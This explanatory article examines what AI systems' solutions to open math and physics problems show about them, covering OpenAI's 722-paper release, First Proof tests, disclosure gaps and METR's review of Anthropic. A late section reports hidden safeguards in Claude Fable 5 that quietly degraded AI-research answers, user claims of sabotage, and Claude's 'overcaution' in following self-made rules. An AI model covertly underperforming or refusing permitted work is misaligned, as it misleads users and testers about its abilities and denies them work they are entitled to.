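On September 21, OpenAI announced that the model it had begun training in August had solved over 100 open problems, but it did not publish the proofs. The company's mathematicians had not expected such rapid progress, and staff were discussing how to prepare the field.

This meant that a PhD student, for example, couldn't tell whether a private model had already answered their thesis question. If they solved it a week later, they might have to share priority with the company, even though nobody outside it had seen its proof. Mathematicians normally avoid this problem by publishing a result together with its proof, which fixes the date and lets others check the claim.

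Two weeks later OpenAI released far more than it had announced. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. By OpenAI's figures, as summarized in Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), the model fully solved 63 percent of these problems and special cases of another 27 percent. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026).

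The errors came out quickly. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Fourteen others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. But papers that depend on one another are harder to check one at a time. For example, the release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other new results from the same release.

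Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge, says that OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, about 42 percent. Specialists have to read the other 419 line by line, and they also have to check that the formalized statements match the original problems. Universities pay for most of the time spent checking the papers that OpenAI pays to produce.

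Proofs and Prompts published a reaction from Henry Wilton, who cares about more than ten of the problems on the list and expects the checking to take months. He found that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality" and objected that OpenAI names no authors and doesn't submit the papers to journals. He also sees a financial injustice, because the models learned to reason from papers that mathematicians had made freely available.

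OpenAI had answered the point about authors in August, when it wrote that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would be misleading. This is honest about who did the work, but it also means that no named mathematician has staked a reputation on each paper or has to answer questions about it. OpenAI could name a person responsible for each result without calling that person its author.

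Wilton also complained that OpenAI hadn't shared its failure rate. That is only partly right. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI did not explain in any detail how it chose them.

A company can fairly be criticized both for withholding results and for the way it later publishes them. Withholding the proofs left mathematicians unable to tell which problems were still open, and releasing them all at once gave mathematicians more work than they could do. OpenAI could have avoided much of this by publishing the list of solved problems in September and then releasing the papers in batches as specialists checked them. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the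 completion".

The release was nevertheless much better for open research than continued silence. Somebody outside OpenAI re-ran the Lean check of the result about the zeta function, and a follow-up paper appeared within days. Roman Sauer's favourite trick turned up in two of the solutions. Sauer says two earlier papers using the trick, one by Sauer and Sabine Braun and one that extended it, also appear there. Sauer was "stunned" rather than aggrieved. Aaronson rejects the claim that nobody wanted this work, but still thinks mathematicians should press the companies hard to behave better.

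### Rumours and secrecy

Willison compares the Navier–Stokes race with computer security. Anil Madhavapeddy pointed out that a rumour of a bug is now enough to find it, because anyone who hears that a program has an unpatched flaw can set AI agents to look for it. Willison asks whether mathematics now works the same way, so that people who hear of an unpublished solution could spend millions of dollars trying to publish first.

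Rumours have helped inspire at least one company campaign, according to OpenAI, which ran it. When a company hears that somebody has solved a problem, it learns that the problem is within reach, so attempting it becomes much less risky. Such rumours used to matter less because only a few specialists could act on them, and they needed months or years. OpenAI also had a new model that was performing far better than earlier ones, so it might have tried the Millennium Prize problems that autumn anyway.

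Critics predict that mathematicians will stop giving talks about unfinished work, circulating drafts and telling colleagues what they are trying. This is reasonable, because describing a promising approach at a seminar is riskier than before, especially if a model can do the last step. Xiaolei Wu had tried many times with ChatGPT to solve one of the major open problems in his field, nearly all of which were solved in the October release. He guessed that he had failed because he lacked the newest model or enough tokens. Mathematicians in his position have good reason to be careful about what they reveal.

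Buckmaster and Alpöge's behaviour doesn't fit this prediction well. They were already keeping their approach quiet before the rumour spread, and they published sooner when they learned that OpenAI was competing with them. They had planned to spend weeks making the proofs readable, but instead they posted three papers in a hurry, and Buckmaster apologized that one of them "can only be described as AI slop". Competition still harmed open research in this case, because a proof that people can't read is of little use to them, but the harm didn't come from secrecy.

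Secrecy might not work very well either. The pair were discreet, but a rumour still reached OpenAI. It was wrong about which problem they had solved, and OpenAI launched its campaign anyway.

Mathematicians could also change which tools they trust. Axios asked whether researchers can safely use a company's models on unpublished work, and The Next Web adds that the answer currently depends on believing the company. A mathematician who doesn't believe it might switch to a weaker model on their own computer or keep the key idea out of their prompts, and outsiders would never notice. Martínez-Zoroa drew a different lesson. He told Quanta that AI hadn't suited his way of working until recently, but "I'll have to adapt, clearly."

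As of early December 2026, no known study had measured whether mathematicians share less than they did before September. The Association for Human Mathematics has urged people to stop working with OpenAI, but nobody has counted how many have stopped. More than 100 mathematicians publicly discussed the October release under their own names. This is weak evidence of continued openness, because anyone who had decided to stop sharing wouldn't have taken part. Individual stories about secrecy also need comparison with the past, since Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years in the 1980s and 1990s and told almost nobody.

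### Evidence that could settle these disputes

OpenAI's time-stamped prompts would make the Navier–Stokes dispute much easier to judge. They would show whether staff mentioned smooth forces, or moved agents to versions C and D, before the agents' own results gave them a reason to. A reviewer would also need the internal messages about the rumour, since a hint could have influenced a manager without appearing in a prompt. OpenAI says it offered to show its prompts to Buckmaster and Alpöge, but a neutral mathematician would be a better reviewer, because neither side could dismiss the findings as a competitor's opinion.

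OpenAI could search the model's training data for distinctive passages from the pair's Codex drafts, since prompts can't show whether the drafts were in it, and let an outsider confirm the result. Finding no such passages would largely end the suspicion, but finding some wouldn't show whether they helped. OpenAI could then give the same problem to a strong model trained only on data from before August. If that model solved it, this would show that a model didn't need the drafts. A failure would prove little, because the older model might be weaker.

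Researchers could test whether mathematicians have become more secretive by comparing how they shared work before and after September 2026. Seminar programmes show how often people speak about results they haven't yet posted, and acknowledgements in papers show how many colleagues saw an early draft. The most informative comparison would be between fields that lost many problems in October, such as group theory, and fields that lost few. If sharing fell only in the fields that lost many, the campaigns would be a likely cause. A survey could cover what public records miss, such as whether people have stopped using company models on unpublished ideas.

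Complaints about citations depend on an expert happening to recognize their own idea, so they don't provide a reliable error rate. An independent audit could take a random sample of the October manuscripts and ask specialists to list the earlier work that each proof relies on but doesn't credit. The specialists should also examine recent papers by human authors on similar problems, ideally without knowing which are which. If the AI papers leave out many more sources than the human ones, that would support Miller's charge of a systematic failure, and OpenAI would know how much checking to do before the next release.

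## Whether a solved problem shows what a model can do

Companies present solved open problems as evidence of what their models can do. A correct solution proves that a model solved that problem once, with whatever help and computing power it had. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results of this kind an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to mathematics. Somebody deciding whether to rely on a model also needs to know how likely it is to solve the next problem, what that would cost, how much an expert would have to help, and whether the idea behind the solution was already in print.

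### The attempt count

The *attempt count* is the number of problems a company tried its model on, including those the model failed to solve. If a company announces ten solutions, the proofs look the same whether the model solved ten of 20 problems (50%) or ten of 2,000 (0.5%).

The attempt count also changes the price. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, it put the cost of each at less than $2,000 in tokens. If every failed attempt had also cost $2,000, the true cost of a solution would have been:

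| Problems tried | Success rate for ten solutions | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | $4,000 |
| 500 | 2% | $100,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | $400,000 |

OpenAI described the August results as "a selection of ten". Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not reported how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying "yes we did try other major problems without success". An unconfirmed rumour passed on by theHigherGeometer put the number at about 500, which matches the middle row of the table.

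A success rate of 2% would still be remarkable on problems that specialists had failed to solve for years. But a mathematician with one problem to solve would want to know that the model had a 1 in 50 chance of solving it.

A company can also run its model many times on the same problem. If each run has a 1% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 runs succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A computer can find the successful run by checking the proofs if they are written in a formal language. Otherwise, a person might have to read 99 wrong proofs to find the right one, and the reported cost rarely includes that person's time.

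What a solved problem shows about a model also depends on the kind of problem. When Quanta Magazine examined AI's work on Erdős's problems, they had been the source of its greatest successes in mathematics. Many of the thousands of questions Erdős posed take only a sentence or two to state. A model that does well on these might do worse in a field where defining the objects takes a whole paper.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its October release

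OpenAI disclosed much more in October than in August. Its October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried, or 9.3%. The model fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 234 problems, which is about 6% of all the problems tried.

Leech and colleagues call solving 372 out of 4,000 problems (about 9%) "insanely impressive", but note that the success rate in OpenAI's earlier announcement was 45%. Both sets of results apparently came from the same model, which is unlikely to have become much worse in two weeks. More likely, OpenAI moved on to a longer and harder list of problems. A success rate depends on the problems as well as the model, so it means little unless we know how the problems were chosen, which OpenAI has barely explained.

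Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. If OpenAI tried all 500, its success rate on them would be 18%, about twice the rate for the whole list, and the rate would be higher if it tried fewer. It would be surprising if the model did better on famous problems than on ordinary ones, and a list of its failures would show whether it did.

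OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the results, the same ten whose reasoning it summarized. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the company said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people gave the model very little help on most problems, but outsiders can check this for only a few of them. The result mathematicians praised most, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, so it provides the least evidence of what the model does with one prompt.

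OpenAI put the computing behind an average result at three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert "very very roughly" to between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, OpenAI spent between $1,700 and $17,000 for each problem the model fully solved. The failed attempts could easily have cost more, because a model that finds a proof can stop early.

OpenAI released nothing for about 3,600 problems. That total combines two kinds of failure with very different consequences for users. A model might report that it failed, which wastes some money, or present a wrong proof as correct, which can waste weeks of a specialist's time.

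### Three solutions from the public, eight from the companies

First Proof, a group of 11 mathematicians, had already designed a test that makes failures visible. On February 5, 2026, they published ten *lemmas*, minor theorems that help to prove larger ones, from papers they had written but not released. They posted their own proofs encrypted, gave everyone a week to try, and then released the key. Because the list was fixed and public, a company couldn't quietly drop the lemmas its model failed to prove.

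The organizers first tried the best public models themselves. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the models produced confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only those of the ninth and tenth were correct. During the week, amateurs and professionals connected several models so the models could look for one another's mistakes. These efforts proved one more lemma, for a total of three.

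OpenAI and Google did much better with their own systems. Five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Together, the two companies seemed to have solved as many as eight of the ten problems, at least in part.

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* offers several explanations for the gap. The companies might have used better, unreleased models, better software for organizing the models' work, or undisclosed help from mathematicians.

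OpenAI's own account gives some evidence that the extra solutions came from a better model. The company was still training the model when the lemmas came out. An early version solved the ninth and tenth, the same two that the public models had solved, and later versions solved at least three more. But the later versions also had help. OpenAI says its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. First Proof's rules did not allow mathematical help from people. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes the effort as a "chaotic sprint" with "rule-breaking human prompting", and OpenAI admitted that its process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

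Google said that its approach involved "absolutely no human intervention", and its agent solved at least as many lemmas as OpenAI's model. If Google's statement is true, most of the gap must come from better models or better software rather than human help. The organizers had no way to verify the statement.

Parts of some answers were also already available. A proof nearly identical to that of the ninth lemma already existed, so one of the public's three successes may have been closer to a literature search. An archived copy of Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of the proof of the first lemma, but the models still failed to fill in the gaps. Even people who take problems from their own unpublished papers can't be sure that a model has never seen the answer.

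Checking the answers was harder than expected. OpenAI first thought six of its proofs were probably right, then accepted that its proof of the second lemma was wrong. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said the models had solved maybe eight lemmas but "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Announcing only those eight would have made the models look far more reliable than they were.

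### A stricter second round

For the next round, the organizers ran every system themselves, under rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each system had to use models that anyone could access by May 28, 2026. It received ten new problems at once and had 24 hours to work on them without asking anyone for help. The organizers could publish the code, outputs and logs.

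Four systems took part: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses*, programs that call public models and organize their work. Academic teams from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA, and Princeton built the harnesses. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two referees read each one. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions needed, major revisions needed, and rejected. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

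Four systems together produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems, meaning solutions that needed minor revisions at most. Two more problems had a solution that might have worked after major repairs. No system made substantial progress on the tenth, a problem in metric geometry. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best single system got six or seven of the ten basically right.

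The choice of problems made this a hard test. In April, the people who wrote the problems had tried them on several public models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The models solved none of the ten that the organizers later used. Five weeks later, systems built on public models solved seven of those ten. Newer models may explain part of the improvement, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not in the April trial, but the extra time and the harnesses probably helped a lot. Anyone who had seen only the April results would have badly underestimated what public models could do.

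The referees' reports include details that a list of solved problems would omit. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new method that impressed the referees. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that its author had already published for a similar problem. Several of the solutions borrowed the author's phrasing, terminology and even labels without citing the paper. Other solutions explained routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one, or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Hairer as saying that with AI proofs "it's actually quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right."

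This round was a much better measurement than the February one, but it covered only public models. The organizers had planned to let companies enter private models if First Proof could run them, but they tested none, so the results can't show why the companies had done so much better in February.

### Two results in particle physics

Matt von Hippel, a science journalist and former particle physicist, raised similar questions about a February 2026 OpenAI paper on *scattering amplitudes*, formulas physicists use to predict what happens when particles collide. The paper gave a simple formula for a type of amplitude, involving particles called gluons, that physicists had generally taken to be zero.

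The human authors had worked out messy formulas for small numbers of particles. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these in a special case and guessed the general formula. An unreleased OpenAI model then reached the same formula and proved it in 12 hours. Anthropic (2026) considered the problem well suited to language models because such models are good at spotting structure in complicated expressions. It also thought the paper would have been interesting even without the simple formula.

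Von Hippel complained in *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (4gravitons) that OpenAI had published neither the prompts nor the outputs. Readers couldn't tell what the model had been asked, whether it had succeeded on the first try or what the run had cost. The prompt mattered because the important step was deciding to look at a special case. If the authors suggested the special case, the model did algebra that would take a student a few weeks, plus a fairly easy proof. If the model chose it for a good reason, it showed some judgment about research.

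Von Hippel didn't think the authors were hiding anything, because physicists don't normally record who did what. But he called leaving this out "entirely inappropriate for a paper showcasing emerging technologies". This seems right. Physicists can use the formula without knowing how it was found, but OpenAI was also presenting it as evidence about a model, and for that purpose the missing details were the most important part. One of the authors did post a transcript for the follow-up paper.

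In August, von Hippel described AI results that would impress him, including the calculation of a certain six-particle amplitude to nine *loops*. The number of loops roughly measures a calculation's precision, and the work typically grows exponentially or faster with that number. The amplitude belongs to N=4 super Yang–Mills theory, a simplified theory that physicists use to develop their methods. Researchers already knew how to do the calculation in principle. In 4gravitons' *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, von Hippel explained that he chose the problem because he thought it needed too much computing power, so an AI would have to find a way around that limit.

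Anthropic employees read the post, and in September the company announced that Claude had done the calculation. The company used a publicly available model and spent about $1,000, more than 90% of it on running Claude and the rest on the calculation itself.

Claude solved the problem, but it was easier than von Hippel had thought. According to 4gravitons' *It Got to My Field*, the known recipe turned out to be feasible with the computing power available, and another group got most of the way to a solution at about the same time with much less help from AI. The result is therefore good evidence that Claude can carry out a long and difficult recipe with little guidance, but almost no evidence about whether AI can get around a real limit on computing power, which von Hippel had wanted to test.

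Von Hippel had not seen the logs. Anthropic paid him to write about the result on its website, though he says he signed nothing and gave his own opinion. The best reason to trust the claim is that Claude's users can try similar calculations themselves, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's unreleased model.

A company has less room to pick a favorable problem when someone else sets the challenge in public. But von Hippel had listed several challenges, and Anthropic announced a solution to one that was particularly easy to verify. It isn't known whether Anthropic tried the others.

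### A nearly perfect score on smaller problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a fixed test of 50 research problems in theoretical physics, contributed by physicists who had not published the answers. The physicists estimated that a world expert without AI could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex with internet access, got 49 right. The run cost $116, or about $2.30 per problem.

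One problem is to redo a black-hole calculation from a published paper in four dimensions instead of five. The agent has to find the right equations, adapt them, and write a program that solves them numerically without breaking down at certain points. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, failed because they used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

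Several of Astra's answers seemed wrong at first. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time. Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

Chandra and colleagues ran the test only once for each agent, so the score has some uncertainty. Treating the 50 problems as a random sample gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 89% to almost 100% for Astra's success rate. Some contributors had used AI tools on their problems, so an answer could have leaked into a company's data. Astra still got 46 right without web search. Many of the problems depend on formulas from papers that the agents did not have, which suggests that the models have memorized much of the literature. A problem with an unpublished answer may therefore still be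 solvable by a method the model already knows.

Astra scored 98% on TheoPhysEval, while a newer OpenAI model fully solved about 6% of the open problems in the October release. Both figures can be accurate because TheoPhysEval tests calculations that experts know how to do, while the October problems were questions that experts had not answered. TheoPhysEval leaves out major open problems because its organizers told contributors to publish those results instead.

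As of October, Chandra and colleagues knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an AI agent working alone. They suggest that physicists reach a concrete calculation only late in a project, after building a theory and finding a good question to ask about it. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when they get stuck. A high score on calculations therefore can't predict success on a major open problem.

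### Open problems compared with fixed tests

Open problems reduce the risk of *contamination*, which means that a model has already seen the answer. The exception is when a published solution has gone unnoticed, as happened with GPT-5 in October 2025. A fixed test starts to lose its value as soon as its answers are public. One of the TheoPhysEval solutions appeared in print shortly after the experiments ended.

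Who pays for a fixed test can also matter. In January 2025, Epoch AI faced criticism because OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to many of the questions and answers. First Proof has since accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it asked the people who wrote its problems not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026.

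A fixed test with short answers is easier to grade, as long as the answer key is right. Once a model is better than the people who wrote the key, some of its answers that are marked wrong will be correct. A formal proof avoids this difficulty because it can be checked without a reference solution. A proof in ordinary prose needs expert referees, and First Proof needed 30 of them for ten problems.

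Open problems are hard to reuse for comparing models. Once a solution is published, a later model may have been trained on it, so researchers can't fairly compare that model with an earlier one on the same problem. A fixed test lets them give several models the same questions under the same conditions. Chandra and colleagues used one to find that Astra solved 49 problems and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved 27.

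Solving an open problem is better evidence than a benchmark score that a model can do original research. OpenAI argues that benchmarks can miss important parts of that work, such as choosing the right abstractions and dealing with vague questions. But most researchers spend much of their time on smaller tasks like those in TheoPhysEval, so a success rate on routine calculations is more useful to them than news of one famous proof.

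Epoch AI has tried to combine the two approaches by turning open problems into a repeatable test. The first version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, had 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, each rated for its importance. In the July 2026 version, Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem, with a limit of one million output tokens per run, so anyone can see the failures as well as the successes. But the test includes only problems whose solutions a program can check, which leaves out much of mathematics.

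### Turning an announcement into a measurement

A company that wanted its solved problems to count as a measurement would need to disclose:

- the full list of problems it tried, and the rule it used to choose them
- the exact version of the model, the number of runs on each problem and the limit on computing
- the prompts, and anything people told the model afterwards
- every proof the model presented as complete, including the wrong ones
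- the total cost, including failed runs and the time people spent checking
- the earlier work that each solution relies on.

First Proof's second round came close to this for public models. Each company has supplied parts of it. The transcripts Anthropic published in August let outsiders study how Claude reached its result on the Riemann hypothesis, but they cover only one run, so they can't establish a success rate. OpenAI's October release reports a success rate but includes too few prompts for outsiders to check how much help the model had.

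A company might not want to announce which problems it is about to try, because rivals could start on them too. It could instead publish an encrypted list before the runs and release the key afterwards, as First Proof did with its answers. This would stop the company from leaving out its failures later, but it could still try thousands of problems in private first and then list only the ones it had solved. To prevent that, someone outside the company could draw the problems at random from a large public collection after the company had finished training the model, and watch the runs.

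## What outsiders can learn about models that are kept private

Outsiders can check a company's list of attempts, or watch its model work, only if the company lets them. Companies don't have to try their private models on open problems, or disclose the results if they do.

### Four ways to handle an open problem

A company can choose not to use its model on an unsolved problem, use it and keep the result private, share the result only with a government or an outside evaluator, or publish it. Who knows what the model can do depends on which option the company chooses.

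| What the company does | Who learns what the model can do | What everyone else can learn | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | Nobody | Nothing, unless another company tries | None confirmed, since OpenAI's rule on cryptography reportedly exempts a small group |
| Tries and stays silent | Staff with access | Rumours and leaks | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 15 to 20 |
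| Tells only a government or evaluator | Staff and the people they tell | Whatever those people may repeat | The details of the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found |
| Publishes | Everybody | The result, and as much about the method as the company includes | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 20 |

If a company says nothing about a problem, outsiders can't tell whether it never tried the problem, tried and failed, or solved it and didn't announce it. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Silence would be much stronger evidence if the company named the problems it had tried and promised to publish every solution by a fixed date.

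A company that tries a problem and stays silent at least knows the result, but one that forbids attempts has to guess, as outsiders do, whether its model can solve the problem. Suppose its managers think there is a 50% chance that the model can solve it, and that a model able to solve it would succeed in 80% of serious attempts. If they forbid the attempt, their estimate stays at 50%, whereas a success would settle the question and one failure should lower the estimate to about 17%.

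### What Anthropic knew in August

Anthropic's August run on the Riemann hypothesis shows how easily a company could misjudge its own model. The run produced a better bound on the zeros, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct" of the request, and Claude's first assessment of the finding was sceptical.

Anthropic said it didn't expect the techniques Claude used to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scientific American also reported that the problem was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

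Both statements may well have been right about the techniques. The November proof developed from a different technique, Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. But a reader could easily have taken the statements as evidence about the model, and Claude helped prove the hypothesis three months later.

If Anthropic had told its staff in August to leave the hypothesis alone, its evidence would have been hundreds of failed ideas and a partial result that seemed to lead nowhere. A sensible manager would probably have concluded that Claude was years away from a proof.

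### From the proof to the announcement

Alpöge made the discovery late on November 15, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). His timeline ends on November 16 with a proof of a more general version. Before Anthropic listed its shares, he messaged Amodei, its chief executive, to ask about "my ability to announce". The shares began trading on November 19, in an offering that raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. On November 20, Alpöge posted a four-page note and the proof in Lean on his website.

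For those few days, only Alpöge, Anthropic's leadership and presumably some colleagues knew about the proof, so people who bought shares on Thursday did so without that information.

The dates led some people to suspect a motive. Alpöge wrote that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with the company's leadership (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). He also called the cynical interpretation of the timing false (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The dates don't determine who is right, because a company that wanted to impress investors could have had reasons to announce either before or after a listing. Companies often limit what they say around a share offering, which might explain the constraint, but this is a guess.

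### Forecasts made without inside information

Just before the announcement, the median date on Metaculus for a proof was 2035. If the chance of a proof were the same in every period, that date would imply a chance of slightly under 1% for any 40 days. Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast by Claude, which put the chance at only 0.05% for a 40-day window and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

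Reviewing its mistakes, Claude found that the biggest was failing to treat the question as evidence that somebody might already have a proof. Forecasters on Metaculus had a similar problem, because for several days they were predicting the date of something that had already happened inside a company.

Inside information would have helped forecasters only late in the process. A forecaster who had read every document at Anthropic in August would have found little reason to expect a proof that year. By early November, someone who had talked to Alpöge might have thought a proof much more likely. Yudkowsky's argument that the hypothesis was a warning sign named in advance therefore has a practical weakness, because the public may see such a sign only when the company decides to show it.

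### What the published proof lets people check

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no written paper. Outsiders could check the theorem without trusting Anthropic or having access to Claude, and they did so within a day. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) They checked four things:

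- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which existed before the proof.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement, and not a subtly altered one.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

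The checkers worked on an exported file that can't run code, so malicious instructions hidden in the original files couldn't have made them give a wrong result. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The check finished the same day and found no errors in any of the 175,187 modules.

These checks settle whether the theorem is true, but reveal very little about how Claude and Alpöge found the proof. Outsiders depend on Alpöge's note for that. He writes that he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right analogue of that setting, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Torres notes that Quanta contrasted these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

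The proof is excellent evidence of what an unreleased Claude model can do with a very good number theorist, but much weaker evidence of what the model could do alone. The Lean code doesn't show how many other problems Anthropic's staff had tried or what the work cost.

### The limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5

Outsiders can test a public model themselves, but the results can mislead them if the company has secretly limited what the model will do. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that made it less effective at some AI research. The safeguards affected researchers using the model to create competing AI models, according to *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026).

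Anthropic disclosed the safeguards in Fable 5's system card, the document in which a company describes a new model and its tests. But the card also stated that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user", as Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reports. Fable 5 would not refuse or pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic listed three ways in which it might make the answers worse:

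- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra or selected parameters, and so changes the model's behaviour cheaply.

Most people accept that a model will refuse some requests, but researchers were furious that this one might appear to cooperate while giving them poor work. Critics also called the policy monopolistic because it affected people building rival models. By June 11, Anthropic had apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and was abandoning the policy.

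A hidden limit of this kind lowers scores on outside tests. Let p be the model's normal success rate, f the share of tasks that trigger the limit, and q the success rate on those tasks. A tester then measures

(1 − f)p + fq.

If the model would normally solve 60% of the tasks, and the limit cuts that to 20% on half of them, the tester measures 40%. The tester cannot tell from the answers whether the model is limited or is a weaker model that scores 40% without a limit. If the model openly refused the affected tasks, the tester could exclude them and measure the true rate of 60% on the rest, assuming the two halves were equally difficult.

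The system card warned testers that scores on AI research might be too low. Without the warning, they might have concluded that Anthropic's technology was much worse at AI research than it was. But they still couldn't correct the scores, because they couldn't tell which answers the safeguards had affected.

The complaints returned in November, after the release of Fable 5.2. Pietro Schirano, a developer who says he once did contract work for Anthropic, wrote that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine learning research. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning when the model responds to users. But he added that "we limited some AI research skills in training, like kernel work". Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip.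 He said this left Fable 5.2 roughly as capable in this area as Opus 5.5, another Claude model.

Two days later, Arbus said that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. This could explain some bad answers, but users' stories alone can't show whether it explains most of them.

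A limit imposed during training misleads outsiders in a different way. If Fable 5.2 is poor at writing kernels, a test of that skill will measure the product accurately, but the result won't mean that Anthropic can't build a model that is better at it. The same could happen with cryptography, where OpenAI and Anthropic said in December that they were adding safeguards. If a public model then fails to find an attack, that won't be evidence that the companies' private models would fail too.

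### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, had much better access. For 11 weeks ending on October 29, 2026, it had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

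METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the improvement was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier estimates might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

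Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago. It doesn't mention that the finding applies only to well-specified tasks, which matters because much of research is deciding what the task should be.

Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including private models changed the estimate of how fast AI is progressing. Someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, but that argument fails when private models are included.

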